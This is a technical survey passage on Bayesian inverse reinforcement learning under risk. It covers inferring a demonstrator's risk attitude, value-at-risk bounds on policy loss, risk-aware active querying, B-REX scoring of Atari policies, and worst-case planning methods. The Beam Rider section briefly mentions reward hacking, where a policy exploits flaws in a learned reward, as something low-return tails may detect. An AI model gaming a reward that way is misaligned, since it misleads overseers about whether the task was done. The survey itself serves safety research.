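Both models can explain why the driver pays a toll of 6 when a crash costs 40. If she judges a gamble by the average of its worst 20% (a CVaR at α = 0.8), half of that tail is a crash, so she treats the short cut as a sure cost of 20. She would pay the toll at any α above 1/3. From her choice, the learner can infer only that she is either risk-neutral with a crash cost above 60, or risk-averse with a crash cost that could be lower. Watching her pay a thousand times wouldn't narrow this down, except through any information in her rate of mistakes.

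Now suppose she has to choose between a certain crash and a certain detour that lowers her reward by 50. Neither option involves chance, so her attitude to risk doesn't affect her choice. She takes the detour if a crash would lower her reward by more than 60, and she takes the crash if it would lower her reward by 40.

If she takes the crash, it costs her at most 50, so the short cut costs at most 5 on average, and she must have been risk-averse to pay 6 to avoid it. If she takes the detour, a crash costs her at least 50, but she could still be risk-averse. The learner can then offer detours with other fixed costs to find the crash cost more precisely. Afterwards, it can vary the toll and measure her attitude to risk by the toll at which she switches to the ice. If a crash costs 40, a risk-neutral driver switches once the toll exceeds 4, while the driver with the CVaR at α = 0.8 switches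 only at 20.

She needn't be risk-averse at all, of course. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, replace the expectation in the Q-value with a rule based on prospect theory, a psychological model in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. They note that in experiments with one-off decisions people are typically risk-averse about gains but risk-seeking about losses. Suppose the driver sees both the toll and the crash as losses, and a loss of $x$ feels like $x^{0.8}$. Then she pays the toll only if a crash costs more than $6\times10^{1/0.8}$, about 107. For her, the risk-neutral figure of 60 is too low. (Prospect theory also says that people misjudge the likelihood of events. If she overweights the 10% chance, her threshold comes down again.)

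### Why one environment is not enough

Even if the learner knows every reward, it can infer very little about a utility function from one choice. Set $U(0)=0$ and $U(-40)=-40$ to fix the units. Paying the toll then implies only that $U(-6)\ge -4$, which leaves the curve between −6 and −40 largely unconstrained. Suppose another road offers a choice between scraping a wall, a sure loss of 20, and a 40% chance of a crash. The crash gamble has an expected utility of −16. Two risk-averse drivers who both pay the toll can choose differently here. A driver with $U(-6)=-4$ and $U(-20)=-17$ gambles, while one with $U(-6)=-3$ and $U(-20)=-13$ scrapes the wall.

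Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utility functions that perfectly fit a person's behaviour in one environment may have no optimal policy in common in another, whether the new environment differs in its transitions or in its rewards. Even in the original environment, a policy that is almost optimal under one utility function can fall short of optimal by at least 1 under the other, on a scale whose length is the number of steps. So imitating someone using a utility function that merely fits her behaviour may not reproduce her attitude to risk.

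The paper proves that a person's behaviour in every possible environment would uniquely identify their utility function, given at least three states, two actions and two steps. The learner would have to see all of the person's optimal deterministic policies for every combination of transitions and rewards, which is impossible in practice. For a finite number of environments, the paper gives one algorithm that checks whether a proposed utility function fits the demonstrations, and another that finds one that approximately fits. Neither can choose among the utility functions that fit. All of these results assume that the reward function is known, and the paper leaves learning the reward and utility functions together to future work.

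An unknown reward function adds its own ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the classic result for a risk-neutral person with known transitions and a known discount factor. One can assign any number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and change the rewards to

$$R'(s,a)=R(s,a)+\Phi(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\Phi(s')]$$

without changing her behaviour at all. On the icy short cut, ignoring discounting, one reward function might charge 40 for a crash. Another might charge nothing for a crash but 4 for driving onto the ice. A risk-neutral driver behaves the same under both, because the average cost is 4 either way.

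The two reward functions differ for a risk-averse driver, because the short cut is a gamble under the first and a sure cost of 4 under the second. She would pay the toll of 6 only under the first. So if a designer fits the rewards with a risk-neutral model and then plans with a CVaR over outcomes, the amount of caution depends on which of the equivalent reward functions the prior happened to favour. A second environment helps here too. If the city sands the road and the chance of a crash falls to 1%, the short cut costs 0.4 on average under the first reward function and still 4 under the second. If the driver is risk-neutral, she would then pay a toll of 2 only under the second, so her choice would show which is right.

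In *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023) identify a person's cost function and attitude to risk together by choosing which questions to ask. Their learner has a finite list of candidates, each with a cost function and a risk measure. It designs a choice for the person, then reduces each candidate's weight according to how bad the person's pick would be under that candidate. They prove that any two different candidates would lead to different picks in at least one choice, and that even random questions eventually put all the weight on the right candidate.

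This requires at least three outcomes that differ in how bad they are. If the only outcomes are a crash and no crash, everyone prefers the action with the lower chance of a crash, however risk-averse they are. In the driving example, the third outcome is paying the toll.

Cheng and his colleagues score a question by multiplying two regrets. Each regret is the extra cost, under one candidate, of taking the option that is best under the other. If a question uses a guaranteed detour of cost $k$ to tell a crash cost of 40 from one of 70, its score is $(k-40)(70-k)$, which is highest at $k$ = 55. In their simulations, questions chosen by this score identified the right candidate much faster than random ones. However, the proofs assume that the true candidate is on the list and that the person always answers optimally.

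A learner will never observe someone choosing between a certain crash and a certain detour, so it has to ask people what they would choose or infer how bad a crash is from repair bills and insurance choices. People's answers may differ from what they would actually do.

### A joint posterior over reward and attitude

A Bayesian learner can keep both explanations open by treating the attitude, $u$, as a second unknown:

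$$P(R,u\mid D)\;\propto\;P(R)\,P(u)\prod_t \frac{e^{\beta C_{R,u}(h_t,a_t)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta C_{R,u}(h_t,b)}}.$$

Here $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$, and $C_{R,u}(h,a)$ is the certainty equivalent of taking action $a$ after history $h$. If $u$ is risk-neutral, this gives the same probabilities as the standard likelihood.

In this constructed example, a crash costs either 40 or 70, and the driver is either risk-neutral or evaluates costs by CVaR at α = 0.8. Each of the four combinations has a prior probability of 25%, and $\beta$ = 0.5. The driver pays the toll of 6 on five trips. The learner then asks whether she would choose a guaranteed crash or a guaranteed detour costing 50.

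| Attitude and crash cost | After five tolls | Then she picks the crash | Or she picks the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| risk-neutral, 40 | 0.1% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| risk-neutral, 70 | 4.5% | under 0.1% | 8.5% |
| risk-averse, 40 | 47.6% | 99.9% | 0.6% |
| risk-averse, 70 | 47.8% | under 0.1% | 90.9% |

After the five tolls, the learner is fairly sure that she is risk-averse but has almost no idea what a crash costs her. A learner that considered only the two risk-neutral rows would be 98.5% sure that a crash costs 70. If she then picked the crash, that learner would conclude instead that a crash costs 40, and would have to treat all five tolls as mistakes.

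The prior over attitudes matters a lot while the evidence is ambiguous. If the learner had started with only a 5% probability that she is risk-averse, then after five tolls it would have assigned about 53% to risk aversion and 73% to a crash cost of 70. It would still have learned the crash cost from her answer to the question.

The calculation is trivial with four combinations, but a realistic problem takes much more computation. If $u$ is a utility function over the whole return, the planner has to track the reward so far as well as the current state. With 100 states, 20 steps, and rewards between 0 and 1 rounded to the nearest 0.1, there are about 200 possible totals and so about 20,000 pairs of state and total. The learner has to plan over these pairs for every proposed reward function. It also has to recompute the reward so far at every step of every demonstration, because that total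 depends on the proposed reward function.

PolicyWalk's shortcut no longer works either, because expected utility isn't linear in the rewards even when the policy stays the same. The posterior probably also has long ridges along which a larger penalty for crashing offsets weaker risk aversion. A random walk that changes one number at a time would move slowly along such a ridge.

### How far current methods go

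The planning step has become much cheaper for risk-neutral models. The sampler ValueWalk, from *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), proposes Q-values instead of rewards and then computes the rewards that would produce them:

$$R(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_b Q(s',b)\Big].$$

Computing rewards from optimal Q-values takes one step, whereas computing optimal Q-values from rewards requires solving the whole decision problem. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also works from Q-values to rewards, but it replaces sampling with a variational approximation, using a neural network to fit a Gaussian distribution over the Q-values. On 100 random 8×8 gridworlds, its 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90% of states, compared with 52% for an earlier variational method. It also learned to play Pong and Space Invaders from raw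 pixels about as well as a strong imitation method that gives no posterior.

The approximation is less accurate in its tail than at its centre. In the gridworlds, policies optimised for the CVaR of the worst 10% of the approximate reward posterior scored 49.7 under a reference posterior from ValueWalk, while policies optimised using ValueWalk scored 62.1. On this scale, a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100 under the true reward.

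The trick might extend to a risk-averse demonstrator. If she applied a CVaR at every step to the value of what comes next, the learner could replace the expectation in the equation above with that CVaR and still obtain the rewards in one step. This wouldn't work for a utility function over the whole return, because the value of an action would then depend on the rewards already received. The published method keeps the Boltzmann model with expected returns, so it makes posteriors over rewards practical, but not joint posteriors over rewards and attitudes to risk.

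*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) presents a method for learning from risk-averse demonstrators. It treats the reward in each state as random and compares whole distributions of returns instead of averages. In a small gridworld, one goal had a fixed reward and the other a random reward with a standard deviation of 1. The demonstrator chose the fixed reward in nine runs out of ten. From this, the method recovered the variance of the random reward, while a Bayesian method that matched only averages did not. In a simulated running robot with a 10% chance of a heavy penalty at high speed, the method reached a return of 3,469, compared with 3,540 for the demonstrator and 1,259 for a method that assumes risk neutrality.

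However, Wu and his colleagues fix the risk measure in advance, normally a CVaR over the worst 5%, rather than inferring it from the demonstrations. They report that the results hold up as long as the measure isn't too far from the demonstrator's real attitude, and they list learning it as future work. The gridworld result depends on this assumption, because a demonstrator could avoid a goal either because its reward is variable or because it is low.

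Using their reward distribution as a posterior would also be a mistake. The method draws a new reward at every step of a run, but an error about what a red square is worth to the driver stays the same for the whole run.

| Work | Demonstrator's attitude | Reward function | Learner's caution about the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramachandran and Amir | assumed risk-neutral | posterior | none |
| Singh and colleagues | fitted | known, or fitted as one estimate | none |
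| Cheng and colleagues | fitted | weights on a finite list | none |
| Lazzati and Metelli | fitted | known | none |
| *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | assumed risk-neutral | posterior | optional CVaR |
| Wu and colleagues | fixed in advance | distribution for each state and action | none separate from outcome risk |

No published method seems to estimate the demonstrator's attitude to risk and then plan cautiously under the remaining uncertainty about her reward function, although such a paper could easily have been overlooked. Combining the two steps would not be very difficult. A learner could sample pairs of a reward function and an attitude from the joint posterior, then score policies with the certainty equivalent as $H$ and a CVaR as $L$.

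The designer would still have to decide whether the car should copy the driver's attitude to risk. Suppose the five tolls are the only evidence, as in the second column of the table of probabilities, and the toll on the next trip is 12. A learner that copies her attitude scores the icy short cut at about −27 on average over the four combinations, so it pays the toll even without adding any caution. A learner that uses the same posterior but plans for expected returns takes the short cut at every α, because even a crash penalty of 70 lowers its average return by only 7.

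## Bounding a policy's loss with value at risk

A designer can use a posterior over reward functions to check a policy before anyone relies on it, whether it comes from a planner, another learning method or a programmer's guess. The policy has some loss under each reward function in the posterior, and the designer wants an upper bound that this loss probably won't exceed.

Brown and Niekum compute such a ceiling from samples:

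1. Draw $N$ reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_N$ from the posterior, for example with PolicyWalk.
2. For each one, find the best policy $\pi^*_i$ and compute the loss of the policy under test, $Z_i=\rho(\pi^*_i,R_i)-\rho(\pi,R_i)$.
3. Sort the losses from smallest to largest, $Y_1\le Y_2\le\dots\le Y_N$.
4. Return the $k$-th loss, $Y_k$, with

$$k=\Big\lceil N\alpha+z\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)}-\tfrac12\Big\rceil.$$

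The brackets mean rounding up, and $z$ depends on how confident the designer wants to be in the estimate (1.645 for 95%). In the notation of the two rules, the procedure uses a mean for $H$ and a VaR for $L$, applied to losses instead of returns.

Doubling every reward would double every loss, so a bound on the loss is meaningful only if the scale of the rewards is fixed. Brown and Niekum write each reward function as a weighted sum of features of the state, such as "in the left lane" or "touching another car", and fix the scale by requiring the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1.

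### Why the 961st loss out of 1,000

With 1,000 samples and α = 0.95, the procedure returns the 961st loss. The 950th loss would underestimate the VaR about half the time, because the number of sampled losses below the true quantile varies by chance. That number has a mean of 950 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1000\times0.95\times0.05}$, about 6.9. Adding 1.645 standard deviations to the mean and subtracting 0.5 gives 960.8, which rounds up to 961.

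The formula approximates a binomial distribution by a normal one. The exact rule is that $Y_k$ reaches the true quantile whenever at most $k-1$ of the samples lie below it, which has probability

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\binom{N}{i}\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{N-i}.$$

By this rule, the 961st loss has a confidence of about 94%, and the 962nd is the first to pass 95%. The difference hardly matters with 1,000 samples, but it does with a few dozen. With 30 samples, the formula returns the largest loss, and the chance that this loss reaches the true quantile is only $1-0.95^{30}$, about 79%. There is no higher-ranked loss to use instead, so a designer who wants 95% confidence at α = 0.95 needs at least 59 independent samples. At α = 0.99, the minimum is 299.

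Samples from a Markov chain aren't independent, because each step starts from the previous one. Brown and Niekum run the chain for 10,000 steps, discard the first 100 and keep every 20th after that, which leaves 495 samples. If the remaining samples are still correlated, the index should be higher. For example, if 1,000 samples carry only as much information about the quantile as 200 independent ones, the standard deviation rises from 6.9 to 15.4 and the index from 961 to 975. No choice of index can correct for a plausible group of reward functions that the chain never visited.

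### The risk level and the confidence level

The procedure has two percentages that are easy to confuse, especially when both are 95%. The risk level α sets how much of the posterior the upper bound on the loss must cover. The confidence level concerns only the sampling and is the probability that the returned loss is at least as high as the true α-quantile.

More computation reduces only the sampling error. With the value-at-risk level and the confidence level both set to 95%, the procedure returns the 99th smallest loss out of 100, the 961st out of 1,000 or the 9,536th out of 10,000. The index approaches the 95th percentile as the sample grows, but 5% of the posterior still gives losses above the bound however long the chain runs.

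In the red paving example, suppose the posterior probability of "keep off" is 3%. Crossing loses nothing if the driver treats the paving as road, and 94 if she doesn't (the 4 for going round minus the −90 for crossing). The 0.95-VaR of the loss is 0, because there is a 97% probability of no loss. At α = 0.98, the VaR is 94. Brown and Niekum suggest setting α according to how catastrophic a failure could be and how risk-averse the user is, and note that α is usually at least 0.9 in practice.

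### How tight and how accurate the bound was

Brown and Niekum first tested the bound on 200 random 9×9 grids. Each cell had one of eight features with unknown weights, and each move went in the intended direction 70% of the time and sideways otherwise. The demonstrator acted optimally.

In one comparison, they used two methods to bound the loss of policies from an existing imitation algorithm. The older bound, by Syed and Schapire, relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true mean.

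| Demonstrations | 0.95-VaR bound | 0.99-VaR bound | Hoeffding-style bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 1.14 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 47.53 |

The older, Hoeffding-style bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to fall to 0.94. With these weights and a discount factor of 0.9, no policy can lose more than 10, so that bound is uninformative until it has over 200 demonstrations. The 0.95-VaR bound was at or above the true loss in 98% of cases, and the 0.99-VaR bound was in all of them.

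Part of this saving comes from stronger assumptions. The VaR bound needs a prior over reward functions and a model of the demonstrator's mistakes, while the Hoeffding-style bound needs neither. In the test, the prior and the model were both essentially right, because the true weights were drawn from the learner's uniform prior and the learner assumed a nearly perfect demonstrator (β = 100) when the demonstrator was perfect. Under those conditions, Bayes' rule implies that the true loss falls below the 0.95-VaR at least 95% of the time. The bound's accuracy in the test therefore confirms that the sampling works, but it is weak evidence that the bound would be accurate with human demonstrators.

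The second test was a simulated motorway. The learner saw 100 steps of a driver who changed lanes at random but never hit anything or left the road. It then had to rank three policies without knowing any true reward function. Brown and Niekum compared the VaR bound with a worst-case bound. To compute the latter, they found the feature whose discounted total differed most between the demonstration and the policy, and assumed that the driver cared about only that feature.

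| Policy | Collisions | 0.95-VaR bound | Worst-case feature bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| prefers the right lane, avoids cars | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The VaR bound ranks the policies correctly, while the worst-case bound puts the only safe one last. The safe policy spends far more time in the right lane than the demonstrator did, and collisions take up so few steps that they barely affect the feature totals. But a driver who cared only about lanes would hardly have kept changing them, so the posterior assigns such reward functions little probability. (The VaR bounds are less impressive as measurements. The policy that ignores other cars has a bound only 28% higher than the safe one.)

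Brown and Niekum also used the bound to improve a policy, by changing one state's action at a time as long as this reduced the 0.99-VaR. In a small grid, a single demonstration showed that red cells were worse than white ones, but not by how much. The improved policy avoided the red cells, while the policy for the most likely reward function crossed some of them. This kind of search doesn't scale well, since VaR is hard to optimise.

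### When the bound falls below the true loss

Brown and Niekum repeated the grid test with a demonstrator who took a random action 20% of the time. With β above 1 and up to 10, the 0.95-VaR bound was still highly accurate and tighter than the worst-case bound. With β = 50, the VaR bound often fell below the true loss.

Suppose the demonstrator chooses between two actions, and a random slip leaves her 0.1 worse off. Under the model, the probability of that slip is 27% at β = 10 but only 0.7% at β = 50. A learner that assumes β = 50 will therefore shift its posterior towards reward functions under which the slips were good choices. The policy being tested may do well under those reward functions and still do badly under hers.

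Raising α does not reliably fix the problem, because the higher quantile comes from the same shifted posterior. The bounds got tighter as β increased, so a designer who judged them by tightness would have picked the worst setting. Brown and Niekum leave tuning β to future work.

The procedure guarantees that, if $R$ is drawn at random from the posterior $P(R\mid D)$, the loss is at most $Y_k$ with probability at least α, apart from sampling error. The guarantee applies to the actual driver only if the prior and the model of her behaviour are right. A wrong assumption about her attitude to risk can undermine it just as a wrong β does.

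### Choosing what to ask

A single bound for the whole policy doesn't show where the policy might fail. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compute a separate VaR of the loss for each starting state. Their learner asks the demonstrator what to do in the state with the highest VaR, updates the posterior and repeats this until every state's VaR is below a threshold. At α = 0.99, a car with a 5% doubt about the red paving would ask about the paving before asking which of two similar streets the driver prefers, even if it were completely uncertain about the streets.

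An older method queries the demonstrator where the learner is most uncertain about the demonstrator's action. Brown and colleagues show how this can waste a query. In a small grid with coloured cells, the older method selected a state beside a blue cell for a second demonstration, although every route from that part of the grid had to cross blue. The VaR method's query concerned a yellow cell that the policy could avoid. In random 8×8 grids with 48 features, VaR queries reduced the policy loss quickly and outperformed both the older method and random queries.

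In another variant, the learner shows the person a short run of its own policy, and she marks the good and bad parts. A method that maximises information about the reward function achieved a lower loss than the VaR method for the same number of questions, but it took 866 seconds per question, compared with 0.01 seconds for VaR.

One weakness is that a high VaR at a state may be due to a mistake the policy would make later. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-state example. In the first state, one action earns 2 and the other −2. Both lead to the second state, where one action earns 10 and the other −10. The learner knows the amounts but not which action earns which.

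With a discount factor of 0.9, a learner that guesses wrong in both states loses 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22 if it starts in the first state and 20 if it starts in the second. The 0.9-VaR is therefore higher for the first state, so the learner asks there. If half of all runs start in each state, the average loss before any question is 10.5. A reliable answer about the first state reduces it to 9.5, while an answer about the second would have reduced it to 1. To fix this, Bajgar and his colleagues suggest counting only the loss from the next action and assuming the best behaviour afterwards. The losses are then 4 and 20, and the learner asks about the second state.

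Bajgar and colleagues' own method selects the question whose answer should give the most information about which of the policy's actions are wrong by more than a set tolerance. In 10×10 grids with only two possible starting states, a version that gives more weight to frequently visited states reduced the true loss to zero by the 50th question and did better than VaR queries. In 8×8 grids where a run could start anywhere, VaR queries did about as well as the new method. Bajgar and colleagues call VaR queries a strong option despite the counterexample.

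### Deciding when the demonstrations are enough

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the bound as a stopping rule. To give the threshold a meaning, they divide the policy loss by the loss of a policy that acts at random. The ratio is 0 for the best policy and 1 for one that is no better than random. The learner keeps asking for demonstrations until a 95% confidence bound on the VaR of this ratio falls below a threshold that the user chooses, such as 0.3. (A second version stops once the policy beats an existing one by a chosen margin.)

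They compared the VaR rule with two simpler stopping rules in two discrete tasks (a grid and a driving task) and two continuous ones (a lunar lander and a task with a lava pit). One rule stopped when the policy hadn't changed for several demonstrations in a row. It often stopped too early, since consecutive demonstrations may repeat the same information. The other rule set some demonstrations aside and stopped when the policy agreed with all of them. It was about as accurate as the VaR rule, with no statistically significant difference, but it needed more demonstrations.

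Eleven people then taught a simulated robot in the grid and driving tasks. With the VaR rule and a threshold of 0.3, they demonstrated what to do in 22% and 25% of the states, compared with 45% to 69% under the other rules. They also rated the resulting policies slightly higher, at 4.3 and 4.2 out of 5 compared with 3.0 to 4.0, but the differences weren't statistically significant. The participants gave suboptimal demonstrations 14% of the time in the grid task and 8% of the time in the driving task.

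In a simulated test of noise, the VaR rule stopped wrongly less than 5% of the time until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. This is more encouraging than the failure at β = 50, but Trinh and colleagues describe varying the share of suboptimal demonstrations and not the assumed reliability, which decided the outcome in the earlier test. They suggest estimating each person's reliability beforehand in a calibration stage.

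A smaller problem is that the 95% confidence applies to a single check, so a learner that checks the bound after each of 20 demonstrations has 20 chances to stop because of a lucky set of samples. This matters mainly when the true VaR is just above the threshold. A cautious designer could split the 5% error over the 20 checks, which raises the confidence for each to 99.75% and the index from 961 to 969 out of 1,000. Drawing more samples would also help.

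Bajgar and colleagues give a theoretical guarantee about how long the questioning might last. They require the policy to be "probably approximately correct" (PAC), which means that its loss is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ under the posterior. This is the same as requiring the VaR of the loss at α = 1 − δ to be at most ε. Their guarantee allows Boltzmann mistakes with a known β, whereas earlier guarantees for learners that choose their questions assumed a perfect demonstrator.

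The proof has three steps. If no policy meets the requirement yet, there must be a state where the learner's current action has a probability of at least δ/|S| of being wrong by (1−γ)ε or more. Seeing what the demonstrator does in that state then yields at least a certain minimum of information on average. And since the learner's initial uncertainty is finite, this can't go on forever. The expected number of questions is at most

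$$\frac{4\log(3)\,|A|^3\,(|A|-1)^4\,|S|^2}{\delta\,\big(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\big)^2},$$

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.

For a 10×10 grid with four actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, this comes to about 1.5 trillion. In experiments on a grid of that size, with the same ε and δ, the version that weights states by visits met the requirement within 50 questions. The theorem shows that the process ends, but it is useless for predicting when. Its probability is also calculated under the posterior, so the guarantee does not cover errors in the model of the demonstrator.

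### Scoring Atari policies

To compute a policy loss, the learner needs the best policy for every sampled reward function. In a video game, where the states are images, finding even one can take hours. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) proposed Bayesian reward extrapolation (B-REX) to avoid this computation, and *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) developed it further.

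B-REX learns from ranked trajectories. A neural network, trained beforehand on the demonstrations, turns each image into 64 features and then stays fixed. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, with weights $w$. If $\Phi_\tau$ is the total of the features along trajectory $\tau$, the return of that trajectory is $w^\top\Phi_\tau$, and the model of the rankings is

$$P(\tau_j \text{ ranks above } \tau_i\mid w)=\frac{e^{\beta w^\top\Phi_{\tau_j}}}{e^{\beta w^\top\Phi_{\tau_i}}+e^{\beta w^\top\Phi_{\tau_j}}}.$$

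The learner computes the totals once, and after that each sample takes only a few multiplications. With 12 demonstrations and the 66 comparisons between them, a laptop drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes. The standard method would need more than ten hours of training for a single sample.

Evaluating a policy takes equally little computation. The learner runs the policy to estimate its average feature totals and multiplies them by each sampled $w$. This gives the policy's return under each $w$, but not the best possible return. B-REX therefore puts a lower bound on the return instead of an upper bound on the loss. It reports the 5th percentile of the returns, which is the VaR of return at α = 0.95. This number means little on its own, but it can be used to compare policies.

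In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to break bricks. Brown and colleagues scored several policies under a posterior from demonstrations that had earned at most 32 points. They then added two more ranked trajectories and scored the policies again.

| Policy | Game score | Mean return | VaR of return | Mean, after two more rankings | VaR, after two more rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| barely trained | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
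| partly trained | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| trained on the most probable reward function | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
| does nothing | 0.0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

The last policy never releases the ball, so the game goes on until it times out. It scores nothing, but on average it looks three times as good as the partly trained policy, so a learner that used only the mean could mistake it for the better one. Its VaR shows the problem, since it is much lower than the partly trained policy's, though still higher than the barely trained policy's.

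The contrast is greater in the shooting game Beam Rider, where doing nothing has the highest mean return of the policies tested, 102.5, but a VaR of −1,557.1. A run lasts 99,994 steps, so these are about +0.001 and −0.016 per step. Small differences in the value that reward functions assign to an uneventful step therefore add up to very large differences in return over the run. Brown and colleagues suggest that low returns in the tail of the distribution may help to detect reward hacking, in which a policy exploits a flaw in the learned reward.

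The best policy in the Breakout table had by far the worst tail. They attribute this to the demonstrations, which never reached the upper rows of bricks and so left open the possibility that the player should hit only the lower ones. Its longer runs probably contribute too, since it played for 8,780 steps on average and the partly trained policy for about 1,020. Rejecting every policy with a low VaR would have eliminated the only one that plays well.

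After the two extra rankings marked one run of this policy as better than all the demonstrations and one run of the do-nothing policy as worse, both policies were ranked correctly. So in this case the low VaR was most useful as a sign of where to ask for more feedback, much as in the work on choosing queries.

The exact figures also depend heavily on the features. In their 2019 paper, Brown and Niekum trained the network differently, and doing nothing in Breakout had a mean of 6,256.2 and a VaR of −134.9, while the policy trained on the most probable reward function had a VaR of +75.7. Both versions flagged the do-nothing policy, but only the later one also flagged the good policy. Brown and Niekum acknowledge in the 2019 paper that the posterior was less useful for ranking policies in some other games, perhaps because the features fitted the rankings too closely.

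### Measuring the loss as the driver would

Every bound so far measures loss or return as an expectation over chance events. This is the wrong quantity for a risk-averse person, even if the learner has inferred her reward function and attitude to risk perfectly, because a bound on expected loss limits how much average return she might lose and she isn't trying to maximise average return.

Brown and Niekum's procedure doesn't depend on this choice. They point out that any loss that is a function of a reward function and a policy can replace the difference in expected returns. If the learner has a joint posterior over the reward function $R$ and the attitude $u$, it can use

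$$Z_i=\max_{\pi'}C_{R_i,u_i}(\pi')-C_{R_i,u_i}(\pi),$$

where $C_{R,u}(\pi)$ is the certainty equivalent of following policy $\pi$. Sorting the losses and choosing the index work as before.

The driver has paid five tolls, and the next toll is 12. In the joint posterior, the probability that she is risk-averse is about 95.4%. If she is, the ice is as bad to her as a certain cost of 20 or 35, with almost equal probability, although its average cost is only 4 or 7, respectively.

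| Policy | 0.95-VaR of loss in expected return | 0.95-VaR of loss by her own evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| take the ice | 0 | 23 |
| pay the toll of 12 | 8 | 0 |

The two bounds come from the same posterior and recommend opposite policies. (The 0 for paying the toll is a close call, since it relies on the 95.4%. At α = 0.97 it would be 5.)

Brown and Niekum also mention that CVaR could replace VaR in their procedure. CVaR wouldn't help here, because taking the ice has a loss of 0 in expected return under every reward function in the posterior.

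Measuring the loss by her own evaluation takes more computation. Step 2 then requires the best policy by her evaluation for each sampled pair, which may require tracking the reward collected so far. B-REX avoids finding the best policies, but its shortcut of multiplying average feature totals by $w$ works only for expected returns. A learner could instead store each run's feature totals separately, compute the runs' returns under each sampled $w$, and take the certainty equivalent of those returns. This would still be fast with the 30 runs per policy that the 2019 paper used, but 30 runs are too few to learn much about an accident that happens once in a hundred trips.

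## Optimising a policy for the worst part of the reward posterior

A bound can show that a policy is too risky, but to find a better policy for the car, the learner has to optimise against the posterior. Before 2020, most methods planned either for a single reward function, such as the posterior mean, or for the worst reward function that was still possible. Brown and colleagues designed BROIL to cover the range between these extremes.

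### Planning for a single reward function

In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), a designer writes a separate reward function for each of several training environments, and the method treats them all as evidence about one true reward function. It samples from the resulting posterior and chooses the behaviour with the highest expected reward, which is the same as planning for the posterior mean.

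Other methods plan for the most probable reward function, which discards even more information. On the red paving, "road" has a probability of 95%. If crossing scored −900 instead of −90 under "keep off", the mean score for crossing would fall from 5 to −35.5. A learner that planned for the mean would then go round, but one that planned for the most probable reward function would still cross.

### Planning for the worst reward function

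In apprenticeship learning, the learner tries to do at least as well as the demonstrator without knowing the reward function. Syed, Bowling and Schapire, in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (2008), treat the reward as a weighted sum of features with unknown weights $w$. Their learner maximises its worst-case margin over the demonstrator's policy $\pi_E$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{w}\;\big[\rho(\pi,R_w)-\rho(\pi_E,R_w)\big].$$

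They solve this as a linear program, which has a linear objective and linear constraints and which standard software can solve. In their experiments, Syed and colleagues found this up to about 100 times faster than existing methods.

The minimum covers every allowed $w$, including weights that the demonstrations contradict. Even if a driver has swerved around every pedestrian, the learner prepares for the possibility that she likes hitting them. The BROIL paper lists this as a limitation, along with the need for a very accurate estimate of the demonstrator's feature totals and for advance knowledge of which features are good.

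Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, do use evidence to limit what the learner has to prepare for. The evidence is a reward function that a designer wrote for a particular training environment, which they call a proxy. Their model says that a designer is more likely to write a proxy with weights $\tilde w$ if it leads to behaviour that is good under the true weights $w$:

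$$P(\tilde w\mid w)\;\propto\;e^{\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi}.$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average feature total of a robot that follows the proxy in the training environment. If that environment contains no lava, the lava entry of $\tilde\phi$ is zero, and the true weight on lava has no effect on the exponent. So the posterior does not constrain that weight, whatever value the designer wrote for it.

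They tested this in a gridworld called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. A robot that took the proxy reward literally often drove through the lava. A robot that sampled reward functions from the posterior and planned for the worst of them reliably avoided the lava when each terrain type had its own feature.

In a harder version, the robot saw only a list of 50 noisy numbers for each cell, and the designer had forgotten that lava existed. When the proxy was a linear function of those numbers, the cautious robot did about as well as before. When the proxy used the output of a terrain classifier, every method did worse, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

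A worst-case planner can choose the worst reward function once for a whole route or separately at every step. Suppose one sampled reward function gives −10 for sand and 0 for gravel, and another gives 0 for sand and −10 for gravel. A route that crosses one cell of each scores −10 if the planner picks one reward function for the whole route and −20 if it picks one at every step, although no sampled reward function gives the route −20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the step-by-step version because it avoided lava more reliably. They suspect their limited sample caused this difference. For the whole-route version to avoid every dangerous terrain type, a single sampled reward function has to penalise them all.

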